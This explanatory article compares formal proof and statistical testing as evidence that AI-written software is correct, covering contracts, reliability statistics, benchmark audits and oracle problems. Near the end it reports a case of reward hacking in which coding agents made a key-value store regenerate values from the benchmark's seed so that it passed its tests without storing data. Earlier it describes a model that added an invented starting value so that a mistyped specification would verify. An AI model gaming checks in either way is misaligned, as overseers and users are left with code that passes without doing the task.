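# Proof and statistical testing as evidence for AI-generated software: what each can and cannot certify

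## What a proof and a test result each say about a program

Software testing and formal verification are the two main ways to get evidence that a program does what it should. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Formal verification means stating mathematically what the program must do and then proving that it does so, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Both are decades older than AI that writes code. Testing became the software industry's usual method, while proof stayed mostly in research projects, largely because it takes so much work. Kleppmann (2025) recalls in *Prediction* that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of only 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

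Language models have made the choice between proof and testing more pressing. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude models had written more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic is only one AI developer, and presumably a heavy user of its own product. But the article also reports that human review of the code has become a bottleneck, and any heavy user will meet that problem.

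An engineer who releases a payment system, or a supplier who delivers a component to an aircraft maker, signs a statement about the program and is responsible for it, even though nobody may have read the code line by line. What they can truthfully state depends on their evidence, and tests and proofs support different statements.

### A program and its contract

Binary search makes a convenient example, since it is short and anyone who has used a paper dictionary knows the idea. The task is to find a value, the key, in a sorted list. Look at the middle element. If it is too small, discard it and everything before it; if it is too large, discard it and everything after it; then repeat with what remains. A list of a million entries takes at most twenty looks. Here is the program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving things about the code:

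```
method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures  0 <= r ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == key
  ensures  r < 0  ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if key < a[mid] { hi := mid; }
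    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The line that begins with `requires` is the precondition, the condition that the input must meet. Here, no element may be larger than one that comes after it. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition, the condition that the output must meet. If the result is zero or more, it is a position in the array and the key is at that position. If the result is negative, the key is nowhere in the array. The precondition and postcondition together form the specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Programmers also call it a contract, because the caller must meet the precondition and gets the postcondition in return.

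When the program searches the array 2, 5, 7, 11, 13 for the key 11, it first checks the middle position, which is position 2 counting from zero, and finds 7. Because 7 is too small, `lo` moves up to 3. The next middle is position 4, which holds 13. Because 13 is too large, `hi` moves down to 4. On its third check, at position 3, the program finds the key.

On the unsorted array 7, 2, 5, a search for 7 returns −1 even though 7 is there. This doesn't violate the contract, because the caller broke the precondition that the array be sorted. Even for a sorted array, the contract can allow more than one answer. In 4, 4, 4, a search for 4 may return any of the three positions, so two programs that return different positions can both be correct.

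### What a test campaign supports

A test runs the program once on a known input and checks the output. The test oracle is whatever the output is checked against. In a hand-written test, the oracle is the expected answer, such as 3 for the search just traced. Working out expected answers by hand is impractical for a hundred thousand random arrays, so the oracle might instead be a slow program that looks at every element in turn, or the postcondition itself, which a computer can evaluate on each output. Checking a general rule on many generated inputs is called property-based testing.

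Fuzzing also runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, but it checks for crashes and other forbidden events instead of wrong answers. A fuzzer would soon catch a version of binary search that reads beyond the end of the array, but it would never catch one that always returns −1, because that version does not crash.

A failed test, given a correct oracle, settles the matter at once. There is a bug, and here is an input that triggers it. Passed tests are harder to interpret, and their value depends on where the inputs came from. Suppose the tester draws them independently and at random from the operational profile, meaning the probability distribution of the inputs that the program meets in real use. Then a long run without failures supports a statement of this form:

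> On inputs drawn like these, failures are rarer than *p*, with confidence *c*.

The confidence *c* describes the test campaign, which would have exposed a failure with probability at least *c* if the program failed at a rate of *p* or more. At 95% confidence, a program that fails at exactly rate *p* still has a one in twenty chance of passing every test. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time, so a clean record can be weak evidence. Passing the same 1,000 tests is strong evidence against a much higher failure rate, because a program that fails on one input in 100 would pass them all about four times in 100,000.

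A test result applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If every test array had fewer than ten thousand elements, the tests give no information about how the program handles an array of two billion.

### What a proof supports

A formal proof shows, in steps that follow fixed logical rules, that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows. The checker can be small even when the surrounding software is large. Lean, a programming language in which people also write proofs, is a big system, but its creator, Leo de Moura, explains in the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that a user who wants to rely on a result has to trust only the kernel, the part that checks proofs. Users can also export a Lean proof and run it through separate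 checkers, two of which have themselves been verified by proof.

An accepted proof supports a statement of this form:

> For every input satisfying *P*, in the machine model *M*, the output satisfies *Q*.

*P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition. *M* is the mathematical description of a computer that the proof relies on. It defines how integers behave, what memory is, and what each instruction does. In Dafny, the type `int` represents the mathematical integers, which have no maximum. Integers in most compiled programs have 32 or 64 bits, and this difference causes a well-known flaw in binary search.

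The second statement contains neither *p* nor *c*. Amrollahi and colleagues describe its sampling error relative to the specification as zero.

| | Test campaign | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | On inputs drawn like these, failures are rarer than *p*, with confidence *c* | For every input satisfying *P*, in the machine model *M*, the output satisfies *Q* |
| Inputs it covers | Those that the sampling distribution makes likely | All that satisfy *P*, however rare |
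| Object of the evidence | The compiled program on a real machine | The program text, under a mathematical model of the machine |
| Loses its force when | Use shifts to other kinds of input, or the oracle was wrong | A caller violates *P*, the machine departs from *M*, or *Q* leaves out something that matters |

The proof and the tests can each catch failures that the other misses, so the proof is not simply a stronger result, equivalent to a test campaign with *p* set to zero. The tests ran compiled code on an actual processor, so they could have exposed a compiler bug, whereas a proof about the program text normally assumes the compiler is correct. The proof, however, covers every input that satisfies *P*, including rare ones. This matters because an attacker may deliberately search for an input that ordinary users would hit only once in a million runs.

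### Dijkstra's remark

Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) argues that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" He drew this conclusion from the example of a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users need every possible multiplication to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's alternative was to argue from the structure of the program, which is what a proof does.

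Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. This is sometimes practical. At 100 million runs a second, a tester can try every value of a single 32-bit integer in under a minute. But trying every pair of 32-bit integers would take nearly 6,000 years, so Dijkstra's point that exhaustive testing takes too long still holds after half a century of faster hardware. Binary search has far more possible inputs than that, because it takes a whole array.

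The remark also does not refute the statistical claim. "Failures are rarer than *p*" means that bugs seldom matter on a certain kind of input, not that there are none, and for many products that is good enough. Dijkstra would probably have replied by pointing to program size. He noted that the chance that a program with many components is correct is roughly the product of the chances for its parts. With 500 components, each 99% likely to be correct, that product is below 1%.

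### Rice's theorem, and why proofs are possible anyway

Testing cannot establish that a program is correct, and no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it meets a specification. The second limit follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to any property that concerns what a program computes, rather than how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for all programs.

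The binary search contract shows why. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program meets that contract, including the requirement that the program eventually finishes. For any program *R* and input *x*, we could build a new program that runs *R* on *x*, discards the result, and then carries out a correct binary search. The new program meets the contract if *R* halts on *x*, and fails it otherwise because it never finishes. We could then use the tool to determine whether *R* halts on *x*. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, so the tool cannot exist.

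The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but a given program can still be proved correct. Somebody finds a derivation for that program, by ingenuity or by long search, and the checker confirms that each step follows, a finite, mechanical task. To prove that a loop terminates, for example, it is enough to name a quantity that shrinks with every pass and cannot shrink forever, such as `hi - lo` in binary search.

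A signer who relies on proof is not guaranteed an answer. A correct program may go without a proof because nobody has found one, or because none exists in the chosen logic, so a missing proof is not evidence of a bug. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, write programs for 189 small tasks in Lean. They then gave it up to 50 attempts to prove each test-passing program correct and up to 50 more to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong, and left another 113 test-passing programs with no proof in either direction.

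### When a model is the author

In a traditional project, the programmer, the tester and the author of the requirements were often different people, so one might catch another's misunderstanding. A single language model can write the code, the tests, the specification and the proof. Someone who signs off on all four has to ask whether each of the other three is independent of the code, which matters more for some than for others.

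Authorship matters least for the proof. Kleppmann observes that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing one, because the checker will reject anything invalid and the model will have to try again. Whoever signs off on the program needs an independent checker, but doesn't need to care who found the proof.

A model that misread the task when it wrote the code may write the same misreading into the tests' expected answers, so that the faulty code passes. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models on three collections of programming tasks. It used only programs known to be faulty, excluding those with the most obvious faults, and counted how often a model's tests exposed the fault. Tests written in the same session, after the faulty code, caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh session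 from the task description alone caught 25%. The models were mostly small, inexpensive ones, so both rates may be higher for the strongest systems.

A second problem with such tests is that inputs a model has picked because they look interesting are not a random draw from the operational profile. They may be excellent for finding bugs, but they don't justify stating a *p* and a *c*.

The specification is the hardest case because a checker takes it as given. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, a talk at the University of Tartu, Vojdani (2026) describes a system whose user asked for a number sequence but mistyped the formula. The specification could not pass verification with the error in it, so the model invented an extra starting value. Everything then verified, but from position 5 onwards the program computed different values from those the user had meant.

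The same problem can arise with binary search. Without the second `ensures` line, a method whose entire body is `return -1` would satisfy the contract. A model could supply a valid proof that it does, and any correct proof checker would accept it.

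## How many failure-free tests support a given reliability claim

A short calculation links the number of failure-free tests to the *p* and *c* that a signer can promise. It works the same way for binary search and for a reactor's shutdown system, whether a person or a model wrote the code. But it holds only if the tests meet certain conditions, and generated code makes some of those conditions harder to meet.

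### From a clean record to a number

Let *p* be the program's failure probability per demand, the chance that it gives a wrong result on one input drawn from the operational profile. The program passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is

> (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 1,000, (1 − *p*)^*n* is about 0.905, so 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing such a bug. Passing all 1,000 therefore gives less than 10% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000.

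To reach a higher confidence *c*, the tester needs enough tests that a program failing at rate *p* or worse would pass them all with probability at most 1 − *c*. The borderline program, which fails at exactly rate *p*, has the best chance of slipping through, so it is enough to require (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *c*. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

> *n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Claim: the program fails on fewer than | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
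|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more failure-free tests, but supporting a failure probability ten times lower at the same confidence level takes ten times as many.

For small *p*, the *n* in the 95% column is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and that of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is most useful in reverse. After *n* failure-free tests, the failure probability is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A thousand failure-free tests therefore support a claim that the failure probability is below about 1 in 333.

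Whether a given failure rate is good enough depends on how heavily people use the program. A service that fails on 1 request in 10,000 and handles 10,000 requests a day will fail at least once on about 63% of days.

All these figures assume no failures. A tester can plan to allow one failure, but then needs about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995 for the 1-in-1,000 claim, and has to choose that plan before testing starts.

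### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the test campaign. It is not the probability that the program being tested meets the bound, a distinction Salako and Zhao (2022) draw in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

When a model can easily generate many programs, using test results to select one makes those results weaker evidence of its reliability. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, each failing on exactly 1 input in 1,000, and a script keeps those that pass 2,995 tests. About five will pass. They are no more reliable than the other 95, although their failure-free records would normally support a claim of higher reliability. Choosing the program first and then testing it on fresh inputs avoids this problem.

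Someone who wants a probability about the program itself has to use Bayes' theorem, which means starting from a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed about *p* before the tests. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) worked out formulas of this kind in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*. The simplest prior is uniform, with every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each clean test multiplies the weight on a value *x* by 1 − *x*, so after *n* of them the probability that *p* is at most *b* is

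> ∫₀ᵇ (1 − *x*)^*n* d*x* / ∫₀¹ (1 − *x*)^*n* d*x* = 1 − (1 − *b*)^(*n*+1)

This is the earlier formula with *n* + 1 in place of *n*, so the Bayesian calculation requires 2,994 failure-free tests instead of the classical 2,995.

The near-agreement is a little misleading, because a uniform prior is a strong assumption. It assigns a 50% probability to the program failing on more than half its inputs, and only a 0.1% probability to it failing on fewer than 1 in 1,000. Few people would believe that of code from a good model. A more favourable prior reduces the number of tests needed, but somebody must justify it, and a regulator may not share the developer's optimism.

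Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give the general solution. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program fails on no more than 1 input in 100,000 and makes no claim about the other 10%. Before any tests, the worst-case chance that the program gets through its next 10,000 demands without failing is 81%. After 10,000 failure-free tests, by their formula, it rises to 88%. Most of the assurance in this example comes from the prior belief, so that belief should get most of the scrutiny.

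### Why a billion hours is out of reach

For a system that runs continuously, engineers usually count failures per hour. The rule of three still applies, so supporting a claim of one failure in *T* hours takes about 3*T* hours of running without a failure. An often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

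The requirement is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it amounts to about a one in ten chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since this level of reliability is needed, the question is whether a cleverer use of test data can demonstrate it.

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical number of failure-free tests can establish the reliability such software needs. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait for a first failure is 114 years.

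Another approach is to fix each bug as testing finds it and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extrapolating the curve, they estimated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

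Redundancy does not remove the testing problem, because a redundant system's reliability depends on how often its versions fail together. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the system then has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, that chance could be anything up to about 1 in 100. Experiments cannot settle which figure applies, because acceptably rare joint failures are too rare to observe. In an experiment that both 1993 papers cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. One reason is that some inputs are harder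 than others, and versions written by teams with no contact can still fail on the same ones.

Language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program, which has revived the idea of having several versions vote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, where a backup is most useful. Several of the models were small or old, and the stronger ones had more distinctive failures, so a good mixture of current models might do better. But to support a claim at the one-in-a-billion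 level, it would still need evidence of independence that no feasible experiment can supply.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who starts with no useful prior knowledge, *t* hours of failure-free operation give an even chance of another *t* hours without failure. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours. A strong prior could make up for missing test hours, but in their example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and will test for only a thousand must come close to believing the million-hour figure before testing begins.

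Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that numerical reliability claims are possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require them everywhere, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

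Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), partly to correct their supporters. Many had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What testing can show depends on the system and the budget. They wrote that faster computers had already made much longer simulated campaigns feasible, which shifted the doubt from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted.

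A simple function that runs 100 million times a second can complete three billion tests in half a minute. If none fails, that is enough on paper to support a claim of one failure in a billion demands. In that time, however, nobody can get a correct verdict on every output or build a test generator that matches real use to one part in a billion. The 1993 arguments remain sound for large real-time systems. In such cases, engineers often design the surrounding system so that it never needs its software to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, told assessors never to assume a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

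### The conditions behind the formula

The calculation assumes that the test inputs come from the operational profile, that the runs are independent, that the oracle is correct, and that the code that passed is the code in use. If any of these assumptions is false, the calculation still gives a result, but it is no longer a valid measure of the program's reliability.

Choosing test inputs that match real use is usually the hardest part, since nobody has used a new program yet. If 1 real input in 200 is of a kind that the test generator never produces, the program might fail on all of them, so no number of failure-free tests can support a bound on the failure rate below 1 in 200. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude agents rewrite ten Linux utilities from their manuals, including `make`, which programmers use to build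 software. The new `make` passed all the tests the agents had derived from the manual, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Building the Linux kernel and 17 other packages exposed the missing features, and fixing them took about another week.

The same study fuzzed the finished utilities and found 5 distinct failures in the AI-written versions and 19 in the human-written ones. These counts are good evidence about robustness to strange input, but they don't estimate *p* for either group, because people seldom feed random bytes to their tools and a count of distinct bugs doesn't show how often each one causes a failure.

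An attacker breaks the condition about inputs on purpose, so *p* describes only accidental failures. A bug that ordinary users meet once in a billion runs has a failure probability close to 1 when an attacker sends the triggering input every time. The attacker may also need fewer than a billion tries to find that input. While auditing their version of `dash`, a command shell, Shafique and colleagues' agents read the source code, noticed that an error could skip a step that resets the parser, and constructed inputs containing a null byte that sent the shell into an endless loop. The agents were looking for bugs to repair, but an attacker with the source code could work the same way.

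Violations of independence are harder to notice. Test runs may share a cache or a database, or the generator may produce thousands of near-copies of one input. Salako and Zhao analyse this with a model that has one extra parameter, the probability λ that a failure would be followed by another failure. When λ is 0.9, each result depends so strongly on the previous one that 30,000 passed tests provide only about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. When λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a program that fails on 1 input in 10,000 passes the whole campaign with probability 0.9999, however long the campaign is.

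Salako and Zhao also considered an assessor who thinks test outcomes are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that they are positively correlated. In the worst case consistent with that doubt, confidence in the program first rises with the number of clean tests, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a long enough run of successes starts to look like evidence that the tests were too easy or the oracle was broken. The worst case is not a forecast, but it implies that beyond a certain point, checking the test set-up is more useful than running it for longer.

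A faulty oracle weakens the claim. If the oracle recognises only half of the wrong outputs, failure-free tests bound the rate of *recognised* failures, and the bound on the true failure rate is twice as high. In practice, the fraction is rarely known. A second model can easily supply a reference program for comparison, but Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that the two programs will often be wrong on the same inputs, and a comparison cannot detect a shared mistake. Models also cannot be relied on to write the expected answers. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (September 2026) gave models fault-triggering inputs and explicit descriptions of the right behaviour, but their corrected test suites still caught at most about 30% of a set of deliberately hard faults.

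Finally, failure-free tests are evidence only for the version of the code that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so after a repair the count of clean tests restarts from zero unless there is separate reason to trust the change. Human teams release new versions every few weeks or months, whereas an agent can rewrite a file within minutes of its tests passing. Some of these changes do harm. For example, an agent made the AI-written `grep`, a text-search tool, reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines because of a mistaken audit finding. The change was reversed after the manual was reread in the next audit. If the tests had been run before the first change and the program released just after it, the clean record would not have applied to the released version.

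### One program and the model that wrote it

A program's reliability figure is easy to confuse with the success rate of the model that wrote it. A claim that a program fails on fewer than 1 input in 1,000 covers many inputs to one program, whereas a claim that a model solves 90% of tasks covers many programs, usually with one verdict on each.

Benchmark scores are of the second kind, and they also have sampling error. If a model solves a fraction *s* of *N* tasks drawn at random from a larger population, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*). For a score of 90% on 500 tasks, this is 1.34 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.6 points, on each side, so the model's true success rate on such tasks is somewhere around 87% to 93%.

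Results from smaller benchmarks are more uncertain. In the experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 produced proved programs for 35 of the 189 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 29. Each score is uncertain by more than 5 percentage points, so the totals alone do not show which model was better, although a task-by-task comparison might. A newer Claude model passed the tests on every task in a subset of 20. By the same reasoning as in the table, that result supports only a claim that the true success rate is above 86%.

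Even a perfectly measured score applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark, phrased in the same way. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) reports that a state-of-the-art model starts, on average, to produce incorrect programs once two or three words of the task description are replaced with close synonyms. A signer whose colleagues write looser requirements than those in the benchmark should expect a different rate.

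A benchmark score cannot certify a single program, because it doesn't measure how often the bad programs fail. Suppose two models both score 90%, but the first model's bad programs fail on 1 input in 100 and the second's on 1 in 10,000. The signer takes one program from each model and runs 300 failure-free tests on each program. The chance that the program is bad drops from 10% to about 0.5% for the first model, but only to 9.7% for the second.

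Littlewood and Strigini discussed an older form of this confusion in 1993, when companies argued that a product must be dependable because their development method had always worked before. Under a uniform prior, a method that has succeeded on all *n* of its projects has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding on the next. Twenty successes give about 95%, which would be a poor basis for approving a braking system. A model can build up a far longer record than any company's method could, which makes the estimate of its average success rate more precise, but the next program may still be one that fails.

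### Failures that nobody specified

Testing in realistic conditions also exercises the whole program, including its libraries and its use of time and memory, whereas a proof of function covers only the properties somebody wrote down.

In the fuzzing results, for example, the AI-written `ptx`, a tool that indexes the words in a text, took more than ten minutes to process a 2.6-megabyte file with no line breaks. The program would still satisfy a specification that describes only the correct output. Both the human and the AI versions of `grep` hung on search patterns with many consecutive plus signs, because the standard library that handles patterns doubles its memory use with each plus sign. A proof about `grep`'s own code that assumed the library behaves as expected would have missed this. A tester who ran the programs on inputs drawn from real use could estimate a single failure rate covering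 slowness, crashes and library faults, without having predicted any of them.

The oracle must detect a failure when it happens. The human-written version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, crashed on certain text because of a fault in a library. The AI-written version avoided that crash only because it silently discards any character outside the basic English set that a user types at its prompt. This might be a failure for a user with an accented letter in a file name, but Shafique and colleagues' fuzzers did not record it because they checked only for crashes and hangs.

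## How to keep test results meaningful when a model writes the code

Few software teams test with thousands of random inputs drawn from an operational profile. Most keep a test suite of hand-picked cases and accept a change when every case passes. Faulty code can pass a suite for three reasons. The suite may contain no case that triggers the fault. A case may trigger it, but the test oracle doesn't recognise the output as wrong. Or the author may have fitted the code to the tests, so that it works on those cases and fails on others.

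### Too few cases

Coding benchmarks are good for measuring how much a test suite can miss, because researchers have added tests to several of them. A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks, usually with a test suite for each, and a model's score is the share of tasks on which its code passes. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a repeating pattern in which models come to pass nearly every task, somebody finds faults in the passing code, and a stricter version of the benchmark follows.

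HumanEval, from 2021, tests models on writing single functions. HumanEval+ added more tests, and about a third of the solutions that had passed then failed. SWE-bench, from 2024, is closer to a programmer's job because the model must write a patch for a bug report from a real open-source project. An audit called SWE-Bench+ judged 55% of the accepted patches it examined suspicious, though not necessarily wrong. A later project, UTBoost, used a language model to write extra tests, which exposed 92 faulty patches and showed that leaderboard scores had been 6 to 7 points too high.

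SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench from which reviewers removed tasks with vague descriptions and tasks whose tests rejected valid fixes. Some faulty patches still pass. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which 7.8% of the patches that counted as correct failed the project developers' own tests.

SWE-bench Verified was still in use in 2026. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, developers reported a score on it or one of three similar benchmarks with every recent release of a leading model, but rarely reported HumanEval scores because models pass nearly all of its tests. On several prominent benchmarks, however, the top scores had reached the maximum or were too close together to show which models were better.

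Newer benchmarks are meant to measure more than whether code passes tests. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch. A patch earns points for each criterion it meets but scores zero if it fails an essential one. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Six models that had scored within 8 points of each other on version 1.1 were spread over almost 22 points on version 2.0. Stricter grading is only part of the reason, because the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files.

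A signer has no reason to think an ordinary project's test suite is better than these. Amrollahi and colleagues took six since-repaired bugs from the projects behind SWE-bench and found that the projects' own tests did not distinguish the faulty code from the fixed code. Some faults also appear only under conditions that ordinary tests never create. Suppose a database writes each new record to a log and then updates an index that points to it. If the power fails between the two steps, the index is wrong, but a suite that always runs to completion will never show this.

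Even so, tests catch a great deal. On VeriBench, one of the two benchmarks Amrollahi and colleagues used, 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's programs failed the tests before anyone attempted a proof.

### Crashes are easy to recognise, wrong answers are not

Testing more inputs helps only if a person or tool can recognise a wrong output. The difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones is called the test oracle problem, and it is much worse for some faults than for others. No program should read memory outside its own arrays, so the same tool can detect this fault in a spreadsheet or a video player without being told what either program is for. But a payroll program that applies the wrong tax rate returns an ordinary-looking number, and the tester has to know the tax rule to see the mistake.

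Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs, which are faults of the second sort. A logic bug violates an invariant, a rule that the software should follow but that the developers may never have written down. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms hypotheses about what could be wrong and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules and looks for the step that fails. Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values and uses a solver to find an input that reaches a chosen state. The fourth method is fuzzing with the model's help.

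*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a benchmark of 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database engine SQLite, eight in an image library, and four in two compression tools. Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each fix, but not the patch. It had three runs at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any of those inputs made the patched and unpatched versions give different results. In "blind" trials the model had to infer the invariant from the code, while in "informed" trials the researchers supplied it.

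| Method | Bugs found blind, of 21 | Bugs found informed, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 from reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Supplying the invariant nearly doubled the number of bugs found by code review and more than doubled the number found by informal proofs, so much of the difficulty lies in knowing the invariant. Fuzzing hardly improved, presumably because random inputs seldom meet the unusual conditions that trigger these bugs. Newer models are also much better at inferring invariants themselves. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

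All 21 bugs were public, so a model's training data might have included descriptions of some of them. Memorization can't explain all the results, since the team found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and part of the Linux kernel in a separate round. The grader also had the patched program to compare against, which is a bigger difference from everyday testing. A new program has no patched version, so somebody has to judge each suspected bug.

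Fuzzing does far better on security flaws, many of which cause a crash or a memory error. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. Over six months, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45. Both tools found only 25% of the bugs. Comparing their finds this way tends to underestimate overlap, which was roughly 60% in separate experiments, but even that leaves many bugs that only one of the tools could find. When one tool finds nothing, the other may therefore still find bugs. Both can also miss bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that attempts at formal proof uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

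### Code fitted to the tests

A program can also pass its tests because its author, human or machine, found a way to satisfy them without performing the intended task. When an AI system does this to improve its score, researchers call it reward hacking.

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe Jitskit, a group of agents they built to write key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents propose a design, write the code, test it for correctness and speed, and then try to improve it. The main correctness test is a short check that reading a key returns the bytes last written under it.

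After about twelve rounds without progress, the reported speed jumped roughly sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark that supplied the test data computes each value from its key and a small seed. The agent's program had stopped storing the values and instead kept a 16-byte seed for each key, recomputing the value at every read. It passed all the correctness checks because it returned the right bytes for the test data, but it could not have returned data that a user had saved, such as an invoice.

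The trick was fast because the whole data set now fitted in memory. In the paper's sample specification, 250 million 100-byte values take up 25 gigabytes, but the memory budget is 8 gigabytes. 250 million 16-byte seeds take up 4 gigabytes.

Krentsel and colleagues, who include several of Jitskit's builders, trace the failure to two separate omissions. The requirements never stated that the store must keep whatever its users supply, which they admit few people would think to write down. The test data were also predictable in a way that real data are not.

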